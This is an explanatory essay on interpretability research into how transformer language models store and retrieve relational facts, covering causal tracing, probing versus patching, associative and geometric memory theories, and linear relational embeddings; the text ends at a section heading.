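# How language models represent relations and functions between concepts

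## What does it mean for a model to represent a relation or a function?

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Given "The capital of France is", it produces "Paris". Given "hot, cold; tall, short; early,", it produces "late". Each completion depends on a link between two concepts, and some part of the network's internal computation must supply that link. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their outputs, try to find that part.

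A relation links a subject to an object, and a single fact of that kind is a triple, (s, r, o), such as (France, capital-of, Paris), (hot, antonym-of, cold) or (go, past-tense-of, went). The subject comes first, so capital-of runs from the country to the city. This format is much older than language models. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) cites uses of it in symbolic AI going back to 1956.

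In mathematics, a function assigns exactly one output to each input. Past-tense-of comes close to meeting this definition, although "dream" has both "dreamed" and "dreamt". Antonym-of fits less well, since the opposite of "old" may be "new" or "young". Interpretability researchers use the word "function" more loosely, for any task that a model can carry out on whatever input the prompt supplies. A model could represent a function as a list of pairs or as a procedure that works on new inputs. An invented verb such as "blorf" can distinguish the two, because a model needs the procedure to produce "blorfed". For capital-of, a model can't work out "Paris" from the name "France", so it must have stored the pair.

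### Why relations, and not only concepts

One reason to look for relations inside a model is a proposal called microscope AI. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019) described the idea as he understood it from Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Developers would train a model only to predict data, use interpretability tools to find out what it had learned, and let people act on the findings. The model itself would take no actions. The post compares Google Translate, which is useful for its output, with an imagined interface to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in it. According to the post, Olah did not expect microscope AI to compete with AI agents, which act on their own, and he placed most of his hopes in other uses of interpretability, such as checking a model for faults before its release.

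Most of what a person could learn from a model is in the links between concepts, so a catalogue of the concepts alone would not be enough. Suppose researchers find one pattern of activity for France, another for Paris and a third for Lyon. They then know that the model distinguishes the three, but not which city it treats as the capital.

Finding these links in a model would not necessarily teach us anything about the world. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) surveys attempts to extract scientific knowledge from trained models. It reports some success in finding biological concepts in protein models, but a wide gap between prediction and explanation in models that learn physics. It argues that interpretability explains the model, not the world. A triple that researchers read out of a model may be false, so they would have to check it like any other claim.

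### From tokens to a prediction

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting vector (a long list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, write out one layer of GPT-J, an open model that appears often in this research, as

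x_i^l = x_i^(l−1) + a_i^l + m_i^l

Here x_i^l is the hidden state of token i after layer l. The layer takes the previous hidden state and adds two things to it. The term a comes from the attention heads, which move information from earlier token positions to the current one. The term m comes from the MLP layer, which transforms each token's hidden state without looking at any other token. Because layers only ever add, the hidden state is a running sum, and researchers call that sum the residual stream. (In GPT-J the attention heads and the MLP layer work side by side on the same input. In most other models, including the Llama family, the MLP layer comes second and reads what attention has just added.)

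After the last layer, the output layer converts only the final token's hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the token with the highest score is the prediction. In "The capital of France is", the final token is "is", so anything the network has computed at "France" can affect the answer only if attention heads move it to "is". Researchers therefore usually look at the last token of the subject. Hernandez and colleagues describe how that token's hidden state accumulates facts about the subject in the early and middle layers, a process known as enrichment. By about halfway through the network, the hidden state for Miles Davis encodes both his instrument, the trumpet, and his birthplace.

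The running sum also allows a simple diagnostic called the logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It feeds a hidden state from the middle of the network straight to the output layer, skipping the remaining layers. This produces a ranking of possible next tokens at that depth, and the model's eventual answer often appears well before the final layer. When the answer doesn't appear, the result is harder to interpret, because the hidden state may still contain the information in a form that later layers have to convert.

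These hidden states combine information from the weights and the prompt. The weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every prompt. The prompt "The capital of France is" does not contain the answer, so the weights have to supply it. With "Anna lives in Oslo and Ben lives in Lima. Ben lives in", training could not have stored where Ben lives, so the network must keep track of who goes with which city in the text. The list of opposites uses both sources, since the examples determine which relation applies while the weights supply the opposite of "early". (A compact signal called a function vector can carry the choice of task.) The distinction matters for testing because a prompt that already states that Paris is the capital of France tests copying and reveals little about what the weights store.

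### Linear maps, affine maps and the Jacobian

Much of the research on relations is about how complicated the step from subject to object is. The simplest candidate is a linear map, which multiplies a vector by a matrix, so that each output number is a weighted sum of the input numbers. For example, the matrix W with rows (6, 0) and (1, 3) sends (x, y) to (6x, x + 3y), so it sends (3, 1) to (18, 6). Under any linear map, doubling the input doubles the output, and zero goes to zero.

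An affine map does the same and then adds a fixed vector b. With b = (−9, −3), the point (3, 1) now goes to (9, 3). Doubling the input to (6, 2) no longer doubles the output but triples it, to (27, 9). If W leaves its input unchanged, the map only adds b. Such a map is called a translation, and it shifts every point by the same amount in the same direction.

A transformer is neither linear nor affine, but an affine map can approximate a curved function near a chosen point. The matrix of that map is the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes at the point, which shows how much each output number changes for a tiny change in each input number. For example, F(x, y) = (x², xy) has the value (9, 3) at (3, 1). There x² has slope 6 in the x direction and 0 in the y direction, while xy has slopes 1 and 3. These slopes are the entries of W above, and Ws + b, with the same b, is the affine map that best fits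 F near (3, 1). At the nearby point (3.1, 1), the map gives (9.6, 3.1), and the true value is (9.61, 3.1). At (5, 1), which is farther away, it gives (21, 5), and the true value is (25, 5).

Hernandez and colleagues build affine maps of this kind for language models, with the subject's hidden state as input and the final hidden state as output, and call them linear relational embeddings. The error of such a map generally grows with distance from the subjects used to build it. If a map built from a few subjects also works for subjects far away from them, the network's own computation must be close to affine for that relation.

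### Behaviour, probes and interventions

Behaviour is the easiest evidence to collect. For example, one can ask the model for the capitals of a hundred countries and count the correct answers. The count does not show how the model produced them, because both a memorised phrase and a general mechanism can yield "Paris". It can also underestimate what the model represents, since Hernandez and colleagues found that a hidden state may contain an attribute that the model does not output.

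*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the basic method of training a classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from a model's internal representations. A researcher might collect hidden states for country names, train a small classifier to predict each country's continent, and test it on countries held back from training. High accuracy means that the property can be decoded from the hidden states, but not that the model uses it.

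A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the property being probed. Because layers add to a running sum, information that an early layer writes can persist to the end even if no later layer reads it. The probe may also have learned to detect a different property that correlates with the intended one. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested this directly with models trained on tasks that either did or did not require a given linguistic property, such as verb tense or subject number. Probes recovered the property about equally well in both cases.

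To show that a model uses a representation, researchers have to intervene on it, and the standard technique is activation patching. They run the model on "The capital of Italy is" and save the hidden state at "Italy" after some layer. Then they run it on "The capital of France is" and replace the state at "France" after the same layer with the saved one. If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome", the model was using the state at that position and layer to produce the capital.

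Probes and patching can disagree in both directions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the tokens covering the objects with high accuracy, but patching those tokens no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, patching the object tokens flipped the prediction, although probes found little there. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a gap between decodability and causal use in small models of balanced brackets, where the relevant structure is fully known, and in a templated natural-language task. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that separates true from false statements and found that the internal features most closely aligned with it need not be the ones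 that drive the model's behaviour.

Interventions sometimes support a probe's finding, at least partly. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) studies audio models whose late layers encode a speaker's emotional tone more fully than their answers express it. Pushing the hidden state along the direction for a given emotion shifted the answers, so the signal could affect the output. But an artificial push might create a state that the model never produces by itself, so the paper also tested patching in real states from matched recordings, and the result held. Even a clean patching result identifies a state that matters without showing what information it carries, as the work on counting models points out. The strongest evidence that a model represents a relation combines a readout that works on new subjects with an edit that changes the answer in the predicted way.

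### Earlier networks that learned relations

*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) is an early example of a network discovering the structure behind a set of triples. The triples came from two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people, 12 relationships such as father and aunt, and 104 triples in total. Given a person and a relationship, the network was trained to output the second person. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input did not mark any two people as similar, but the information about each person then passed through a layer of only six units. After training on 100 triples, one of those units distinguished English from Italian, another encoded generation, and another encoded the branch of the family, though none of these features had been supplied. The network got all four held-out triples right in one training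 run and three in another.

In that network the relation was just another input. Paccanaro and Hinton (2000), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, instead represented each concept as a vector and each relation as a matrix, so that multiplying the two should give a vector near the one for the answer. Their simplest case is arithmetic on the digits 0 to 9, wrapping round after 9. If the digits are spaced evenly on a circle, 36 degrees apart, "+3" is a rotation by 108 degrees, which carries 4 (at 144 degrees) to 7 (at 252). The method found an equivalent arrangement from 70 of the 90 possible triples, such as (4, +3, 7), and completed all 90. Training had to bring the result closer to the right concept than to the others, because shrinking every vector to zero would be enough to minimise the distance to the right concept alone.

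On the family trees, which yield 112 triples by the paper's count, the method got all 12 held-out cases right. It correctly identified Colin's two aunts even when training included neither fact. But it needed a full matrix for every relation, and a new relation was harder to learn than a new concept. In the arithmetic task, one triple was enough to learn a missing number, while a missing operation usually needed four to six.

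Both systems learned from triples that people had written out. Word vectors, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues made famous in 2013, are learned from ordinary text, yet they seemed to represent relations without being trained to. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen". On this account, a relation is a translation, meaning one fixed offset that works for every pair.

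The usual test of this claim was weaker than it looked. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, showed that it succeeds only because the search leaves out the three words in the question. When those words were allowed, the nearest word was the starting word (the equivalent of "king") 93% of the time. For plurals, choosing the nearest neighbour of the singular, with no offset, was right in 70% of cases, and subtracting the offset instead of adding it was right in 45%. A true offset should also work in reverse, but accuracy fell from 90% from well-known capitals to their countries to 53% from countries to capitals. The offset still contributed something, since in one set of vectors it solved 60% of the analogies, compared with 24% for the nearest neighbour alone.

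*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation for the regularity. The researchers model each word as a set of attributes, such as feminine or royal, each of which independently affects which words appear nearby. Because the effects are independent, they multiply the probabilities of nearby words and so add to the logarithms of those probabilities. Vectors built from the logarithms therefore shift by a fixed amount whenever one attribute changes. The analogies still hold when the researchers delete from the data every pair that exemplifies the relation, such as king with queen and man with woman. An offset can therefore reflect attributes that many words share, even when the data contain no record of the particular pair.

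In the word-vector experiments, the researchers did the subtraction and addition themselves after training, and nothing in the training required the system to get from "king" to "queen". A transformer completing "The capital of France is", by contrast, has to get from the subject, France, to the object, Paris, on its own.

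## How does a model retrieve a fact stored in its weights?

To complete "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", a language model has to retrieve the instrument from its weights. Experiments from 2022 to 2024 divided this retrieval into three stages. First, MLP layers add many facts about Miles Davis to the hidden state at "Davis", a step called enrichment. Second, attention heads carry the relation from "plays" to the final token, "the". Third, attention heads in later layers move the instrument from "Davis" to "the".

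Attention only carries information forward, so the hidden state at "Davis" can't contain anything from "plays", which comes later in the prompt. The lookup at "Davis" therefore has to be general, covering whatever the rest of the prompt might require.

### Enrichment at the subject

The evidence for the first stage began with causal tracing, a form of activation patching that Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They ran GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved all the hidden states. They ran it again with random noise added to the subject's embeddings (the starting vectors for its tokens), which usually stopped the model from answering correctly. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one saved state. If the probability of "Seattle" recovered, they could infer that the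 restored state mattered to the answer.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, at the last subject token after layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall facts about the subject. To test this further, they changed one MLP matrix so that its output for "Space Needle" led the model to answer "Paris". On a standard benchmark, models edited this way gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

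In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues used the logit lens to decode the state at the last subject token. They then measured the share of the top 50 tokens that appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Tony" and "Stark". Removing the updates from ten consecutive early MLP layers cut the share by about 88%, while removing the attention updates cut it by less than 30%. The measure is crude, since a word can appear in an article without being an attribute of its subject, but the difference between the two interventions' effects is large.

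### Moving the relation and extracting the answer

To find out when information reaches the final token, Geva and colleagues blocked that token from attending to chosen parts of the prompt, a few layers at a time. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, and the drop was largest in earlier layers. So the relation reaches the final token before the information about the subject does.

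Geva and colleagues also decoded what attention adds to the final token at each layer. For 68.2% of queries in GPT-2 XL, the model's eventual answer was the top token in at least one of these updates, compared with 31.3% for MLP updates. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state, so attention was doing more than copying the most prominent token. In 30.2% of the cases where attention extracted the answer, the weights of some attention head linked one of the subject's tokens to it. Attention heads therefore seem to store some facts, as well as moving facts that MLP layers have retrieved.

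More recent models also carry information about the relation in their attention heads. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) studied four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained probes to identify which of five relations a text expressed, using what each head writes just before the model produces the object. With five training examples per relation, the probes were about 90% accurate. When the researchers kept only what the heads had taken from the subject's last token, accuracy fell to about 65%, so much of the signal came from other words. These probing results don't show that the model uses the signal.

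### Several weak contributions add up

The three stages suggest that the model first identifies the attribute it needs and then retrieves only that one. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found a less tidy process in Pythia-2.8b. The final hidden state is a sum, and the output layer is close to linear, so they could calculate how much each attention head directly added to the score of each possible answer. They could also split each head's contribution by the earlier token it came from.

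For "The Colosseum is in the country of", some attention heads read from the subject and raise the scores of "Italy" and "Rome". Others read from the relation and raise the scores of many countries, whatever the subject is. Mixed heads do both, and MLP layers at the final token also raise the scores of countries in general. "Italy" scores highest because both the subject and the relation raise its score. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the prompt is about which instrument Miles Davis played. Heads reading the subject might add 3 each to "trumpet" and "jazz", while heads reading the relation add 2 each to "trumpet", "piano" and "guitar". "Trumpet" then scores 5 and no other word scores more than 3, although neither group of heads alone would score "trumpet" above every other word.

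Some heads that read from the subject raise the score of an attribute even when it is irrelevant to the prompt. For example, on "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one head still raises the score of "basketball". This helps explain why wrong but related words often rank high among a model's predictions. However, the dataset was small and handwritten, and preliminary results suggested that in larger models the heads that read from the relation depend more on the subject.

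### What newer models confirm and revise

*Too Late to Recall* (2025) found the same two important sites in every language model it tested: early layers at the subject's tokens and middle-to-late layers at the final token. LLaVA-type models, which add image input to an existing language model, did not use the early site when the subject came from an image, although their underlying language models use it to look up names.

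The roles of MLP layers and attention are less consistent across models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models. In the GPT and Llama families, early MLP layers mattered most. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs had a larger effect. However, cutting off the same attention layers in a second test barely reduced recall. The researchers attribute this result to the cutting method, and attention again mattered more in a third test, which set the outputs to zero. But early attention also combines "Miles" and "Davis" into one name, so disrupting it could prevent recall even if MLP layers store the fact.

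*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) makes a larger revision to the account of Meng and colleagues, who treated the middle MLP layers as interchangeable and conjectured that any one of them could store a given fact. Hochman and colleagues tested which layers the model needs, using 2,000 facts each for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They first found the earliest layer after which the subject's state needed no more processing, which on average was around layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen.

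The researchers then passed the subject's state through only some of the layers up to that point. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the skipped layers received states from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the skipped layers. Most facts required several layers, and these were often not adjacent. In Llama, 33% of the paths through the layers skipped at least one layer, compared with 79% in Qwen. For more than 80% of facts, extending the search into deeper layers turned up a different set that also worked. The researchers caution that a model may never use these alternative layers in an ordinary run.

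In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues showed that the best layers to edit are often not the ones that causal tracing identifies. Hochman and colleagues' findings may explain this result. They suggest that an edit works by changing a necessary step in the computation, wherever the fact is stored. However, most of their prompts put the relation before the subject, so the model's state at "Merkel" could already include information about "mother tongue". They saw no strong effect of word order, but few of their prompts put the subject first, as in "Miles Davis plays the".

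### Facts as links between unstructured vectors

None of these experiments explains how a matrix of numbers can hold a fact. One theory treats the weights as an associative memory, which stores pairs of vectors so that presenting one retrieves the other. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, give each input x a random vector e_x of length 1, and each output y a random vector u_y. These vectors have no meaningful structure, so the vector for Miles Davis is no closer to another trumpeter's than to a stranger's. To store a set of pairs, one multiplies each output vector by its input vector to form a matrix, and adds the matrices together:

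W = Σ u_y e_x^T

Multiplying W by the vector for one input then gives

W e_x = u_y + Σ (e_x' · e_x) u_y'

where the sum on the right runs over all the other stored pairs (x', y'). The first term is the correct answer and the rest is interference. Random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so each product e_x' · e_x is close to zero and the correct output usually remains the best match.

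If the input vectors were exactly orthogonal, the stored pairs wouldn't interfere with each other, but a d × d matrix could store only d pairs. Allowing a little interference raises the capacity to roughly d², ignoring logarithmic factors, as long as each input has its own output. By this estimate, a matrix with d = 1,000 could store on the order of a million pairs instead of a thousand.

Nichani and colleagues extend the idea to triples. In one of their constructions, attention adds the vectors for the subject and the relation, and an MLP layer maps the sum to the answer. They prove that a one-layer transformer can recall every fact if the number of either attention weights or MLP weights grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts. The theory therefore allows facts to be stored in both attention and MLP weights, as Geva and colleagues observed.

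### Facts in the geometry of the embeddings

The associative account keeps the embeddings fixed, whereas ordinary training changes them. Experiments by Noroozizadeh and colleagues (2025) suggested that trained embeddings come to reflect the relations among the things they stand for. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, turn this observation into a theory. In their setting there are N subjects and R relations, and each relation matches the subjects one-to-one with the same pool of N attributes. They prove that a one-layer transformer can answer every query with embeddings of dimension

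d = 6R log₂ N + 1

and a small MLP whose width is also proportional to R log N. For 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, d is 1,153. Doubling the number of subjects adds only 96.

The proof builds such a network by hand. Each attribute gets a code of 6 log₂ N entries, all +1 or −1, and the codes differ enough to tell any two apart. A subject's embedding is the codes of its R attributes laid end to end, followed by a zero. For Miles Davis, block 1 might hold the code for "trumpet" and block 2 the code for his birthplace. The embedding of relation j is all zeros except for the number j in the last position. Attention adds the two embeddings, so the hidden state now contains every attribute of the subject and the number of the relation. The MLP then computes

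Σ ( [v_k − 2|k − j|]₊ − [−v_k − 2|k − j|]₊ )

where the sum runs over the blocks k, v_k is the code in block k, and [ ]₊ replaces negative numbers with zero. In block j the penalty 2|k − j| is zero, and the code passes through unchanged. In every other block the penalty is at least 2, which outweighs entries of +1 or −1, so the block contributes nothing. If the query is for relation 1, only "trumpet" remains.

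This MLP contains no facts about Miles Davis and works as a selector for any subject. The embedding table stores the facts instead, so this design needs about as many parameters in total as the associative one. However, the model reads only one row of the table for each subject, which takes far less computation than running a large MLP.

Ravfogel and colleagues then checked whether training produces such a selector. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts and fitted a linear map for each relation that recovered a subject's attribute from its embedding. Next they froze the network, drew a new set of random facts, and used the maps to calculate subject embeddings that would encode them. The frozen MLP reached substantial accuracy on the new facts, whereas an MLP that had memorised the old pairs should have scored at chance. A control model whose embeddings had stayed random throughout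 training scored close to chance.

When the learned embeddings were too small to hold all the facts (24 to 48 dimensions), 78% to 84% of the mistakes gave an attribute of the right subject but for the wrong relation, such as a person's birthplace instead of their instrument. Models with fixed random embeddings made this kind of mistake much less often at similar accuracy.

### How both accounts could hold in one model

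In a real model, "Miles Davis" is usually more than one token, and many other people are named "Davis", so the starting vector for "Davis" can't be a list of Miles Davis's attributes. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) suggests how the two accounts could fit together. Early and middle layers would look up facts about the subject, much as in an associative memory, and add them to its hidden state. The result would be the superposition that the geometric account describes, and the relation would select one attribute from it.

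Ravfogel and colleagues also prove a version of their theorem in which attention heads replace the MLP as the selector. Each relation has its own head, which copies the matching block from the subject. This is closer to the extraction that Geva and colleagues found. However, Rohweder and colleagues offer the combined account as an interpretation and did not test it directly. Ravfogel and colleagues have evidence from probing pretrained models, but they have not shown that these models use the same selector.

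The results of Hochman and colleagues also suggest that retrieving a fact can require more than a single enriched state. They placed the subject's finished state in all the later layers while feeding the earlier layers states from a different subject. Llama then failed to give the right answer for 44.5% of facts, and Qwen for 56%. For those facts, later tokens also needed information from the subject's earlier, unfinished states.

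## Is the step from subject to object a linear map?

After enrichment, the remaining layers use many non-linear components to turn the hidden state at "Davis" into a prediction of "trumpet". Hernandez and colleagues asked whether a single affine map, their linear relational embedding (LRE), could approximate this whole step for every subject of a given relation.

Once an attention head has selected a token, it multiplies that token's state, after some rescaling, by a fixed matrix. The whole step from subject to object could therefore be close to linear if the later layers mostly copy the instrument from "Davis" to the end of the prompt.

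### Building the map from slopes

Let s be the hidden state at the subject's last token after some middle layer, and let o be the final hidden state at the end of the prompt. For a fixed template such as "[subject] plays the", the network computes o from s by some complicated function F. Take one subject, Miles Davis, with state s₀, and let J be the Jacobian of F at s₀. For a subject with a similar state s, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

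F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀)

This starts from the final state for Miles Davis and corrects it in proportion to how the new subject differs from him. Collecting the terms that don't depend on s turns it into an affine map:

F(s) ≈ Js + [F(s₀) − Js₀]

A map built from Miles Davis alone would reflect his peculiarities, so Hernandez and colleagues average over eight subjects:

W = mean of J_i

b = mean of [F(s_i) − J_i s_i]

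The averages are accurate if F is an affine map plus errors, and the errors in both its values and its slopes cancel out across subjects. Each of the eight prompts starts with the other seven subject-object pairs as examples, so that the model answers with an instrument rather than another plausible word.

This procedure involves no training. GPT-J's hidden states have 4,096 numbers each, so W has nearly 17 million entries. Each Jacobian supplies a complete matrix, whereas eight pairs of vectors alone could not determine that many entries.

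The resulting map changes too little from one subject to the next. When Hernandez and colleagues measured how much F really changes between pairs of subjects, the change was about 2.5 times what W predicted for the sport a person plays, and 4.2 times for capital cities. They attribute the shortfall to layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size before a component reads it. A component that reads s therefore gets the same input from 2s, and changes in the scale of the input don't carry through to the output. The slopes can point in the right direction and still give the wrong size of change. The remedy is to multiply W by a constant β:

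LRE(s) = βWs + b

Rohweder and colleagues explain what goes wrong without β. In their slightly different version of the formula, the prediction is the sum of the average final state of the reference subjects, which is the same for every subject, and a correction for the particular subject. If the correction is too small, the map gives nearly every subject the same answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average state gives "Paris" a score of 10 and "Rome" a score of 9, and the correction for Italy is −0.2 for "Paris" and +0.6 for "Rome". With β = 1, "Paris" scores higher, 9.8 to 9.6. With β = 2.25, the value that Hernandez and colleagues used for GPT-J, "Rome" scores higher, 10.35 to 9.55. In their experiments, raising β from 1 to 2.25 increased the average share of matching answers from 43% to 59%.

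### Two tests of the map

The map's faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the output layer gives the same top token from LRE(s) as from the true final state F(s). It therefore measures agreement with the model's own prediction.

Like a probe, a faithful map might pick up information that the model doesn't use, so the second test runs the map backwards to find an edit. Suppose the aim is to make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis. Cat Stevens is a subject for whom it already does so. Let his states be s' and o'. If the same affine map holds for both musicians, subtracting one equation from the other removes b:

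o' − o = W(s' − s)

The required change to the state at "Davis" is therefore

Δs = W⁻¹(o' − o)

Strictly, β should appear here and make the edit smaller, but Hernandez and colleagues left it out because they found that larger edits worked better. They add Δs to the state at "Davis" and let the rest of the network run normally. The edit succeeds if "guitar" becomes the top prediction, and they call the success rate causality.

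Inverting W directly doesn't work well, because W shrinks some directions almost to nothing and the inverse magnifies them. Suppose W multiplies one direction by 10 and another by 0.01, and we want to change the output by (5, 0.1), where the 0.1 is only noise. The inverse gives (0.5, 10), which is nearly all noise. A low-rank pseudoinverse inverts only the strongest directions and ignores the rest, which gives (0.5, 0). For GPT-J, the researchers kept between 17 and 243 directions, depending on the relation.

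They compared the edit with replacing s by s' outright, which should work at least as well as any such edit. In the relations they plotted, the edit's success closely followed that of the full replacement across layers. Writing the answer's vector into the subject's position produced a different pattern, so the edit was not simply inserting the answer there. After the edit, the model continued "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar live with his band".

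### Results for 47 relations

The dataset contains 47 relations and about 11,000 subject-object pairs. Of the relations, 26 are factual, 8 concern common sense (such as the colour of a fruit), 6 are linguistic and 7 concern social biases (such as the gender the model associates with an occupation). Hernandez and colleagues tested GPT-J, GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B, and repeated each measurement 24 times with different sets of examples. For each relation, they separately chose the layer from which to read s.

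In GPT-J, faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of the relations. Prompt wording made little difference, with four templates for capital cities all scoring between 84% and 87%. GPT-J also correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies, but no linear method exceeded 6% faithfulness for that relation at any layer. The model must compute those answers in a way that these maps don't capture.

Rohweder and colleagues repeated the faithfulness test on OLMo 3 7B, an open model from 2025. The table compares selected relations. The OLMo scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the layer and β using the same subjects they scored. The two city relations had fewer than ten test cases each.

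| Relation | GPT-J, faithfulness | GPT-J, successful edits | OLMo 3 7B, faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 98% | 94% | not tested |
| Verb to past tense | 95% | 97% | not tested |
| Country to largest city | 92% | 99% | 92% |
| Country to capital | 88% | 99% | 88% |
| Adjective to antonym | 69% | 86% | not tested |
| Person to native language | 65% | 87% | 92% |
| Person to instrument | 59% | 76% | 89% |
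| Landmark to country | 36% | 68% | 80% |
| Company to headquarters | 21% | 49% | 54% |
| Person to father | 7% | 28% | 7% |
| Company to CEO | 6% | 31% | 5% |

For nearly every relation, edits succeeded more often than the map's prediction matched the model's. An edit is easier in one respect, because it starts from two final states that the model computed, so the map only has to get the difference between them roughly right.

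Across relations, the two scores correlated at 0.84, which supports the view that a faithful map describes something the model uses. But the figure depends on the settings. Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer and the rank of the pseudoinverse to make the edits as effective as possible. When they chose both for faithfulness instead, the correlation was 0.74. They also picked β = 2.25 because it gave the best agreement between the two scores. With β = 1, the correlation was 0.58.

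Faithfulness also depends on the layer. For the sport a person plays, the map worked on states from layers 7 to 17 of GPT-J and then failed abruptly. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the later layers overwrite facts about the subject with information needed to predict the next word. To test this, they removed the words "plays the sport of", so that the next word after the name was the sport itself. Faithfulness then kept rising through the late layers, as their explanation predicts.

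### Why adding a vector is not enough

The work on word vectors suggests a simpler map, a translation, which adds a fixed vector. Hernandez and colleagues tested this and three other alternatives: decoding s with the logit lens, fitting a linear regression to the same number of examples, and building an LRE from the subject's starting embedding, before enrichment. The LRE built from middle-layer states was the most faithful in all four categories of relation.

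A symmetric relation shows what a translation can't do. Suppose antonym-of meant adding a vector b. Then

hot + b = cold

cold + b = hot

Substituting the first equation into the second gives hot + 2b = hot, so b must be zero, and "hot" and "cold" must have the same vector. *RotatE* (Sun, Deng et al., 2019) identified this flaw in TransE, an earlier method that represents every relation in a knowledge graph as a translation.

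A matrix avoids the problem. Let hot = (2, 1), cold = (−2, 1), tall = (3, 4) and short = (−3, 4). The matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (0, 1) reverses the sign of the first number and leaves the second unchanged. It maps each word to its opposite, and applying it again returns the original word. Sun and colleagues do much the same with complex numbers, representing each relation as a set of rotations. For a symmetric relation, each rotation is either a half-turn or no turn.

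In a transformer the argument needs one more step, because s and o come from different layers. "Cold" has different vectors as a subject and as an answer, so a translation could map each word to its antonym if the difference between "hot" and "cold" were reversed from subjects to answers. But a model can also repeat a word, and for another translation to do that, the difference would have to be the same for subjects and answers. Both conditions can hold only if the difference is zero. Translations therefore can't do both tasks, whereas matrices can.

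A translation also preserves every difference between subjects, while multiplying by a matrix can remove them. This is useful when many subjects share an object, as when many people play the guitar.

### Word forms, and what W and b contribute

Xia and Kalita tested the opposite simplification, which drops b and keeps only the matrix W. They adapted the Bigger Analogy Test Set, which has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, and built maps for GPT-J as Hernandez and colleagues did. On 14 relations between word forms, such as singular to plural or "teach" to "teacher", W alone reached 90% faithfulness, compared with 95% for the full affine map. On the other relations, W alone reached 40% and the affine map 61%. Methods that only add a vector did badly on word forms, but better on the relations where W alone scored low.

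The maps handled some irregular forms, turning "child" into "children" and "woman" into "women". Other results are weaker than they first appear. For nouns ending in "-ness", the top prediction of W was the full noun for only 7 of 48 adjectives, and just the stem for 35. Faithfulness compares only the first token of each answer, so when the tokenizer splits the noun after the stem, a bare stem counts as a match and a map could score well by repeating the subject.

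Xia and Kalita also tested Llama-7b on plurals in languages including German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese. Averaged over those four, W alone scored 56% and the affine map scored 68%. The gap is fairly small, but both scores are well below the English averages for GPT-J. For the typical colour of an object, W alone scored 19% and the affine map scored 70%. The study included no causal test, so its evidence is only about decoding.

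*Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces* reports a similar division in other kinds of model, namely GloVe, which is a set of word vectors, and two models that learn by filling in missing words. A linear map fit relations between word forms almost perfectly but had much larger errors on relations of meaning and factual relations, especially where a word had several correct partners.

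Much of the model's representation of a relation can be in b rather than W. Rohweder and colleagues took 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and built two maps in OLMo 3 7B, one from country to capital and one from country to largest city. The map for capitals named 12 capitals correctly. When they replaced its matrix with the one from the largest-city map and kept the original b, it still named 12. With b alone it named none. In this case, the matrix supplied information about the country, and b determined which of its cities the map named. The reverse swap worked less well, with correct answers for largest cities falling from 12 to 8. For English word forms, however, Xia and Kalita's results suggest that W contains most of what distinguishes the relation.

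### The attribute lens

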